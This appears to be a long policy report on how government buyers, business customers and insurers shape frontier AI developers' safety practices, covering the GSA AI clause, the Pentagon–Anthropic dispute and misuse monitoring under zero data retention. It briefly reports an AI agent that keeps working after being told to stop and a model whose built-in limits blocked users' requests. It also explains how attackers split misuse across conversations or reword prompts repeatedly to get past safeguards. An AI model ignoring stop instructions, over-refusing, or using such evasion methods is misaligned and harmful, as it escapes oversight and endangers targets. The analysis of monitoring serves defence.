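
### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that contracting officers can use immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow.

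According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool or a similar system, if a large language model is a material feature of the system and receives or produces government data. It does not cover a model that a contractor uses only in its own internal systems. Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and keep evidence that they vetted their subcontractors.

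Most of the clause protects data. The June draft gave the government ownership of its data and barred suppliers from using it to train models or for commercial purposes, according to the procurement news service PubKGroup. The final text also protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, an outsider could learn something from a log showing that an agency had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one foreign port, even without seeing the answers.

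GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will 2026, FedScoop). Nvidia argued that publishers of open models could never meet the flow-down terms, so the clause would exclude their models from government work. Palantir, whose platform lets customers run other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The table lists the main changes that followed, based on Wiley's summary and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will 2026).

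| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down | Applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers by role | Applies to subcontractors that do AI work on the system and handle government data |
| Open models | No separate treatment for publishers, according to Nvidia | Terms on foreign control need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
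| Political content | Required "unbiased AI principles" and banned partisan judgments | Requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Government could suspend a model until the supplier fixed its performance | Government can suspend a model at any time |

The comments probably caused some of these changes. Nvidia had asked for obligations that "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down terms do roughly that. The definition of usage context closely resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a GSA hearing in July.

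Tying flow-down to government data solved a problem for publishers of open models, but it also made the clause less binding on frontier developers. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never receives government data, the developer may not count as a subcontractor.

Of the six kinds of practice, the clause covers data handling thoroughly and product security partly. On safeguards on use, it only requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. The contractor can still make the change. The government may run automated assessments of a model it is buying for safety, bias and truthfulness, but these don't oblige the developer to test for dangerous abilities before release.

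The duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy mentions training, but it concerns truthful answers, and a very dangerous model could meet it. The published summaries list no terms on protecting model weights from theft or on the pace of development. The exemption for internal systems means the terms do not cover a developer's use of its own models for research.

Officials could use even the safety assessments for other purposes. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, worried about the government's right to check for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase officials could use to reject a supplier whose views they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology shared some of this concern but thought the final text left much less room for such misuse than the drafts.

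### Government access before release

Testing before release has come through agreements with developers rather than through purchasing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on in May 2026.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. It directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Tillipman reports that the period shrank after technology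 leaders objected.

Although the order creates no licensing scheme, Tillipman argues that government purchasing could make the testing compulsory in three ways. Congress could write a purchasing rule, as it did with Section 508. The White House could issue guidance that agencies then turn into contract terms. Or, without any official announcing a mandate, individual agencies could start giving bidders credit for participating, and contractors could demand participation from their own suppliers.

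The US government already has some of the tools it needs to influence AI developers as a customer. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies test and adopt AI. A presidential memorandum issued days after the order told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. The Department of Energy had already made compliance with the "unbiased AI" principles a condition of award and payment, which shows that a White House policy can quickly become a contract term.

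The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials showed the finished version to companies on 4 August, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

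The public knows about the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees can access it, and log in detail who does. These conditions cover the protection of model weights as well as testing, but only for about a month. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release. Testing at that stage is convenient for the developer, but it comes too late to catch dangers from using the model inside the company.

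It is harder to establish whether purchasing has made any of this compulsory. Wiley's and Will's accounts of the GSA clause don't mention any duty to take part. The companies also had other reasons to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting the government test their models in 2024, before the order, so purchasing pressure in 2026 can't explain why they started.

The government also used stronger powers than purchasing. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, each of which officials had to approve. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,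 told the outlet that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model.

Within days of the order's signing, OpenAI had promised to comply with it, so the action against Anthropic's models did not prompt that promise. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Companies want this partly for contracts, but also for export licences and the chance to shape future law. We would learn how much the contracts matter only if a developer with federal contracts but little else to lose refused to comply.

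Tillipman's forecast may still prove right, since FedRAMP took eleven years to go from guidance to statute. But the secrecy of the tests could stop the requirement from spreading to private buyers the way Section 508 did. A company could read a supplier's accessibility report and compare it with another supplier's. A bank that asks a developer about the NSA's test might learn that the developer took part, but it can't judge what that proves because the standard is classified.

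### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of what happened next from the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. President Trump's government-wide ban followed. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and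 three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute split into two court cases. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon argues mainly that commanders can't depend on a system that might refuse an order, and that elected officials and their appointees should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. It had some evidence for this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the opinion that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way.

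Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It argued in court that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety, exceeded its legal authority, and denied it a proper chance to respond. Anthropic had also negotiated its limits openly, and a law about risky suppliers seems to fit a company that might secretly sabotage its product better than one that writes its refusals into the contract.

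The courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it.

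Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. On retaliation, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

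The majority's point about reliability is a good reason not to build Claude into a weapons system, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using it for ordinary paperwork on a Pentagon project, where an unexpected refusal would do little harm. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors unsure how it affects them.

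Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

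Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, roughly its daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designations put far more revenue at risk because they affected sales to other companies, and Anthropic says they have cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic still kept both limits, so in this case a very large buyer failed to make a developer give up a safeguard on use. The inequality in the first section predicts that Anthropic would give in if it really lost billions and the restrictions themselves bring in little revenue. Its managers may have acted on principle, or they may have expected that giving in would drive away staff and other customers.

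Other developers may have drawn a different lesson. Tillipman notes that they all saw the possible consequences of defying the government. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which angered some consumers (see *User backlash against AI products*), and employees at AI companies protested over military work (see *Refusals, resignations and open letters by staff*). A developer that wants defence contracts now has a financial reason to leave such limits out of its terms from the start. If it did, outsiders would never see a dispute.

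The government's demand for every lawful use also appeared in civilian purchasing. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, released in March, would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft dropped that licence. Suppliers had objected to the first draft, but by June a court had also temporarily blocked the ban on Anthropic, so the objections may not fully explain the change.

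## Business customers and the handling of their data

Business customers have twice got a frontier developer to change how it handles their data. In 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on API customers' data unless they agreed to it. In 2026 customers pushed against a safety measure, and Anthropic stopped insisting on keeping conversation records that it wanted for detecting misuse.

### The no-training default of 2023

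Until 2023 OpenAI could use the text that businesses sent through its API to improve its models unless they opted out. Models can memorise passages from their training data, so a company had some reason to fear that a later model would repeat its source code to a competitor. Since 1 March 2023 OpenAI has required a business to opt in before it trains on that business's API data. It made the change on the day it first offered API access to the model behind ChatGPT, and attributed the change to months of customer feedback.

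Several large companies also restricted ChatGPT that year, but most did so too late to influence the March decision. JPMorgan Chase limited its use in February, but Samsung banned it in May, after engineers had pasted in source code, and Apple set limits the same month. All three were also restricting staff use of the consumer chatbot, which the API change didn't cover. The restrictions more plausibly influenced ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 with the same promise not to train on customers' data.

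Competition probably mattered too. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and promised not to train them on customers' prompts, so a worried business could get nearly the same product on better terms. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission. Legal pressure is a weaker explanation for the API change, because Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT only at the end of March and was mainly concerned with how OpenAI treated consumers (see *Encryption and privacy defaults*).

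OpenAI gave up some training data with this concession, but it could then sell to companies that would otherwise have sent it nothing. Customers still can't check whether a developer keeps such a promise, and many don't fully trust it. Forlini reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) that many security experts think developers could learn how their customers work without training directly on the customers' data. In December 2026, banks and other companies still feared that sharing proprietary knowledge with developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026).

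### Misuse that no single request reveals

A developer that promises not to train on customers' data may still keep it. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) have to apply for it. If OpenAI approves, its automated systems check each request as it arrives and then discard the text.

That works if the request is dangerous in itself, but an attacker can spread the work across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security consultant might ask any of these questions, but the combination is more suspicious.

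Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as honest users to ask each of three particular questions. Someone who asks one of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, which is too low to justify any action. If the questions are otherwise unrelated, someone who asks all three has about a 1 in 11 chance, which is high enough to justify a review. But a system that doesn't keep earlier questions can't combine them, so it would estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each time.

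An attacker can also keep rewording a forbidden prompt until one version works. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 versions have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A developer could catch some of these attempts by counting refusals, without storing any text. Counting refusals wouldn't help with the consultant-like questions, though, because the model has no reason to refuse them.

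Stored records can also expose misuse the customer doesn't know about. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attackers who steal a company's login credentials and use its account, which is hard to spot without a record of how the company normally behaves. Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that continues a task after the user tells it to stop.

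### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models it judged similarly capable. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly on hacking and biology, so that Anthropic can sell it more widely. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which could keep ZDR for older models but had to give it up to use the new ones. Nothing changed for consumers and ordinary business accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

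Anthropic limited what its staff could do with the records. A small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers' software blocked copying and downloading, and recorded every access in a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic normally deleted records after 30 days but could keep those involved in a safety investigation.

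Many customers objected anyway. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini, anonymously, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". He also said the whole industry had rejected the rule, which is surely an exaggeration. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic's Fable Over Data Retention* (15 September 2026) reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk also limited where they used Anthropic's most advanced models.

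In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that frontier developers might absorb their know-how. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said customers "pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in proprietary knowledge. Both companies compete with the developers to some extent, and their products become more attractive if businesses distrust the developers.

Regulated companies had more practical objections. A bank or law firm may be legally restricted in who can see confidential client material, and Anthropic's reviewers weren't among the people permitted. A company may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts when it adds another company that stores sensitive data. Strict limits on what Anthropic's reviewers could do with the data didn't remove these problems, because the customer still had to let an outsider hold it.

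In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic said retention was essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI publicly declined to follow, saying it would continue to offer ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding suspicious patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them.

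The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud storage (recounted in Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced this on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside a new model, Fable 5.1, and promised to phase in EFS from later in the autumn. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

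CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the concession. EFS still requires someone to store the data, and Anthropic's software still monitors it. The customer gains control over where the records are kept and who can read them.

### How the two replacement systems work

EFS and PSP are more alike than the companies' public disagreement suggests. The table compares them with the rule that Anthropic introduced in June.

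| Step | Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud provider for some customers | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer under ZDR; OpenAI in another version |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers could add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| What software reviews | Prompts and outputs over 30 days | A rolling window of traffic | Patterns across related interactions |
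| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only its type and severity |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff; Anthropic's need not | The customer's staff, who may share it with OpenAI |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic describes no role for itself | The customer and OpenAI |

Suppose a thief uses a bank employee's stolen password to plan an attack on another company. Under EFS, the bank stores the thief's prompts in its own cloud account along with its employees' prompts. Anthropic's software scans the recent traffic, detects the change in behaviour and alerts the bank. A bank employee can then read the conversation and cut off the account. The software also checks for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons.

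With PSP, OpenAI would also learn the type and severity of anything its software flagged. It wouldn't see the prompts, but it could use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank could share the conversation in an appeal if it thought OpenAI had made a mistake.

This difference matters most when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A bank has good reason to stop a thief who is using its account, but if a company set up its account to attack others, EFS sends the alert to the attackers. Even an honest company may hesitate to act against an important client or a senior employee. OpenAI can at least respond to repeated severe alerts, though it can't see what caused them. Anthropic's eligibility checks for EFS should keep out some dishonest customers, but they won't help if a customer changes its behaviour later.

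Customer-held encryption keys protect less than they first seem to. The monitoring software has to read the text to look for patterns in it, so it must get the text in readable form at some point. The customer therefore relies on the developer's promise that the software sends out only alerts. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses ways to make such promises checkable. These include confidential computing, which runs software in a sealed part of a chip, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. The talk lists software updates and appeals among the remaining difficulties.

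The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS that OpenAI's design was entirely feasible but hard to verify (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He also said that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. The same is true of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), since security teams now have to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people for this, but a forty-person software company may leave the alerts unread.

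Misuse spread across several customers may also be harder to detect. A careful attacker might use stolen accounts at five companies and ask a few questions from each. When Anthropic held the records, it could in principle compare all five. If each company stores its own, the monitoring software has to pass some information between them, and neither developer's announcement explains whether it does. Customers may weaken detection further by deleting records early. According to the technology news site The Stack, EFS lets them store the data under their own retention policies.

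OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. Its current terms let it withdraw ZDR on particular models from particular customers, with written notice. Under one exception, it stores the text itself, encrypted, and rules out human review unless the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read conversations that the software flags. The second exception is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI applies it to selected customers and Anthropic applied its rule to everyone who wanted the model.

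### The months without full monitoring

Anthropic announced EFS before it was ready. In the meantime, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic could still check each of these customers' requests, but it could not look for patterns across them. Fable's built-in safeguards against helping with hacking and biological weapons stayed in place. But Anthropic had said all summer that checking single requests wasn't enough for models this capable.

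If EFS became generally available on the day of Bonifacic's report, the gap lasted up to 83 days, from 1 September to 23 November. It was shorter for customers in the earlier phases and may have continued for any still waiting or still setting up the storage. Applying does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The announcement doesn't give the number of customers eligible for the interim arrangement, so the amount of unmonitored use is unknown.

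OpenAI may have had a similar gap. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI offered ZDR on Astra to eligible API customers from the start, although PSP was only due to begin rolling out that month. It had, however, strengthened Astra's other protections, including automated checks that block harmful responses.

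### Why Anthropic changed course

Customers had unusual power over this practice because they could see it. An administrator had to switch on retention before anyone in the company could use Fable, so no customer could overlook the rule. That puts q close to 1 in the first section's inequality.

They could also withhold a lot of money. If the rule had cost Anthropic 1% of its third-quarter revenue, the company would have lost $170 million in revenue and, at a margin of 42%, the lower estimate given earlier, about $71 million in profit. That profit would pay for a good deal of engineering. The real loss is unknown, and use of Fable and Mythos is a poor guide to it because a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models in mid-June, within days of the rule taking effect.

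Large customers could put pressure on Anthropic without abandoning it, by continuing to use older Claude models under zero data retention (ZDR) and refusing the new ones. By November, all ten of the largest banks in the Fortune 500 were using Claude in some form, according to Anthropic's figures in PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026).

Regulated customers' refusals were more credible because of their legal duties. Anthropic could have offered a reluctant software company a discount, but that wouldn't have persuaded a bank whose compliance department had ruled that no outsider may hold certain records. So the law added to the pressure on Anthropic, even though no legislature had threatened it over data retention.

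Reuters reported Anthropic's plan a day after OpenAI's announcement of 19 August, but Anthropic had probably started work on it earlier. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies, which would have taken more than a day. Part of the idea was already in its June rule, which left the records in the customer's cloud environment if the customer used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. OpenAI had also started before Anthropic's difficulties in August, since Tetali's talk on the same kind of technology was already listed in July.

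The competing offer probably had more influence on the interim arrangement. Under the plan Popular AI described on 26 August, customers would still have to retain 30 days of data on the new models. Six days later Anthropic promised eligible customers ZDR until EFS was ready. A company that believed its rule was essential would normally have kept it until the replacement worked, though perhaps Anthropic had already intended this and the leak was incomplete. By September any customer that Anthropic asked to wait could go to OpenAI instead, which was about to release a very capable model.

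### The banks' joint negotiation

Some of the largest US banks worked with Anthropic as a group through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight members worked out with Anthropic what a bank would need before it could use the most capable models. They discussed who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

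Negotiating together helped both the banks and Anthropic. A typical large customer spends too little to justify building a new storage system, but eight major banks with the same requirements are a better reason to build one, especially since other regulated companies can use it afterwards. The banks also shared the work of writing the requirements, and Anthropic didn't have to satisfy eight slightly different versions.

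In the announcement, Wells Fargo says its logs stay in its own environment under its own keys "while Anthropic operates the detection". The banks had accepted that someone should monitor their use across sessions, but they objected to Anthropic keeping the data and having its employees read it. This left room for a compromise, which a flat demand for no monitoring would not have done.

The evidence for the banks' influence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting a retreat as a collaboration. Its announcement doesn't mention any threat by the banks to stop buying, and a joint refusal to buy could have caused the banks trouble under competition law. They may only have given expert advice on a change that Anthropic had already decided to make. Help Net Security notes that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers, so smaller companies had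 less chance to ask for a version they could afford to staff.

### A weaker safeguard or a better one

Critics of the outcome can point out that Anthropic called retention essential and then gave it up for some customers for weeks, on the same models. Even now that EFS is running, customers can choose a version in which no Anthropic employee reviews suspicious conversations. Anthropic then loses a way to catch dishonest customers, and probably some knowledge of new attack methods that it could have used to improve its safeguards for everyone.

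The case for EFS is that Anthropic's stricter June rule protected nobody when customers refused it. Suppose 40% of ZDR customers would accept the June rule, and Anthropic's reviewers would stop 80% of the attacks spread over many sessions at those companies. The rule would then stop 32% of such attacks across all ZDR customers. If 90% accepted EFS and their own staff stopped only half of these attacks, EFS would stop 45%. Customers' staff may stop more than half, because they know whether a burst of hacking questions is a security test they ordered.

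This calculation makes EFS look too good if customers who refuse the June rule stay on older, weaker models, where an attacker can do less damage. The calculation is fairer if they move to an equally capable rival that doesn't monitor across sessions. Some could have done that from early September, when OpenAI began offering Astra with ZDR. So the better choice for Anthropic depended partly on what OpenAI did, and customers would have found it much harder to avoid a rule that both companies adopted.

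EFS is probably an improvement for stolen accounts and misbehaving agents, since the customer wants to stop these and is well placed to do it. It looks weaker than the June rule against malicious customers. A system that also sent Anthropic a limited signal, as OpenAI's does for OpenAI, would partly fix this without exposing anyone's text. The interim arrangement is harder to defend because it left a known gap in monitoring, and its main benefit was that customers didn't have to wait.

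Better evidence could change these judgments. Anthropic could plant harmless imitation attacks in consenting customers' traffic and measure how many its software flags, how many the customer's staff stop, and how long they take. It could then compare the results with the same attacks run where Anthropic holds the records. It would also help to know how many companies that refused the June rule now use EFS, which models they used in the meantime, and whether investigators have traced any serious misuse to accounts that had ZDR between September and November. The buyers improved the safeguard if most of the companies that adopted EFS had been using rivals' models without monitoring and their staff act on alerts within hours, but weakened it if alerts mostly go unread or the new customers had only been using weaker models.

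## What insurers have demanded and what they have refused to cover

A bank that argues over data retention is protecting its own records. A liability insurer pays for harm its client does to others, so it has a financial reason to care about people the client's customers ignore. But that reason applies only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover, and insurers have agreed to cover very little of the damage a frontier model might cause in the worst case.

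### How an insurer can change what its client does

Suppose a hospital group asks for $10 million of cyber cover. The insurer sends it a questionnaire, and an underwriter uses the answers to decide whether to cover the group, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter could refuse, or insist that the hospitals keep backup copies an intruder can't reach. The insurer could also charge $45,000 a year without such backups and $30,000 with them. The discount alone would pay for the backups only if they cost $15,000 a year or less.

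The insurer can also make the hospitals pay the first $250,000 of any loss, or send its own engineers to inspect. It can write an exclusion, which removes coverage for a kind of loss, such as damage from acts of war. After an attack, it can investigate and refuse to pay if the hospitals lied on the questionnaire.

Insurers need these tools because insurance makes people less careful. A company that won't bear the cost of a fire has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the cover encourages. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC makes money when AI companies buy insurance, but it did not fund the article.

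Excluding a risk from coverage can make clients more careful, or it can end the insurer's interest in how they manage that risk. In the late 1990s, insurers excluded losses from the year-2000 software bug and pressed clients to repair their systems. Clients knew what the fault was and when it would occur. If there is no obvious repair to make, an exclusion still gives the client some incentive to take care, because the client bears the whole loss, but the insurer no longer has any reason to ask questions, collect data or send an inspector.

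### Can insurers act as regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can get their clients to take precautions. An insurer has to estimate how much harm a client will cause and which precautions are worth paying for, much as a regulator does. It sees claims from thousands of clients, can change its terms every year, and loses money if it judges badly. Car insurers, for example, fund a research institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of safety codes, which communities tend to enforce because insurers grade how strictly they enforce them and set prices accordingly.

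Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such successes are less common than the theory suggests. One reason they give is that an insurer that pays for prevention can lose the client to a rival before it recovers the money. Suppose an insurer spends $30,000 improving a client's security, which cuts the client's expected claims by $20,000 a year. The insurer must keep charging the old price for eighteen months to recover the money, but a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer client a lower price at the next renewal. Insurers chasing market share may also charge risky clients too little.

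A liability insurer can also save money by making its clients harder to sue. After a data breach, cyber insurers often send in lawyers to direct the technical investigation. Schwarcz and two colleagues found that these lawyers discourage investigators from writing reports that a court might make public. Without those reports, the payout may be smaller, but neither the client nor the insurer learns much from the attack.

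Even the sceptics accept that insurers specialising in one industry can reduce losses. Trout finds that the best-known successes nearly all involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Monopoly insurers also do well, and Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that they invest more in prevention. A monopoly keeps the benefit of that spending because no rival can lure away its safer clients.

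But a monopoly insurer could also hold safety back. Courts usually decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry, a research project that raised the accepted standard would expose all its other clients to lawsuits. So the insurer might not want the best companies to improve, even though it would want the worst ones to catch up.

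The strongest evidence that insurance can reduce harm comes from a government mandate. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas, which required oil and gas producers to carry financial cover for environmental damage they might cause. Some small producers left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved. Without the requirement, the producers who left could go bankrupt instead of paying for a clean-up, so they would not have bought cover voluntarily.

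### Cyber insurance after the ransomware losses

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. US cyber insurers paid out about 45% of their premiums in claims in 2019 and around 70% in 2020, as ransomware spread. Insurers responded by raising prices, and the broker Marsh reported that US cyber cover cost 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers also stopped covering companies that lacked offline backups or multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

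Clients responded to insurers' demands. In a 2022 survey of 5,600 IT professionals by the security company Sophos, 97% of the organisations with cyber insurance had changed their defences to improve their insurance position, and 64% had bought new technology or services. Sophos sells such technology, and a change could be minor. Adoption moved slowly outside the insured group. In the UK government's yearly survey, where few businesses had a dedicated cyber policy, about 37% of businesses used two-factor authentication in 2022 and 40% in 2025.

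Insurers weren't the only source of pressure to adopt multi-factor authentication. The attacks frightened companies, and in May 2021 President Biden ordered US federal agencies to adopt it. An insurance requirement probably mattered most at mid-sized companies where the security manager had wanted multi-factor authentication for years and could now tell the finance director that cover depended on it.

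By 2022 claims had fallen back to about 45% of premiums, but higher prices could explain much of the drop. A 50% price rise alone would have cut the ratio from 70% to 47% without preventing any attacks, and prices rose by more than that. Ransom payments also fell worldwide in 2022, before passing $1 billion in 2023. Insurers' claims ratio stayed low in 2023 despite that rebound, so the new security requirements may well have helped, but the ratio can't show how much.

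A 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, provides better evidence because it matched clients' security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients without full multi-factor authentication suffered successful attacks about 1.4 times as often as clients that used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. Partial use did little to reduce attacks. "Hardening", which includes switching off services that a computer doesn't need, was much more strongly linked to fewer attacks, although insurers had emphasised it less. But careful companies may take more precautions of every kind, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The claims figures for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme have the same problem.

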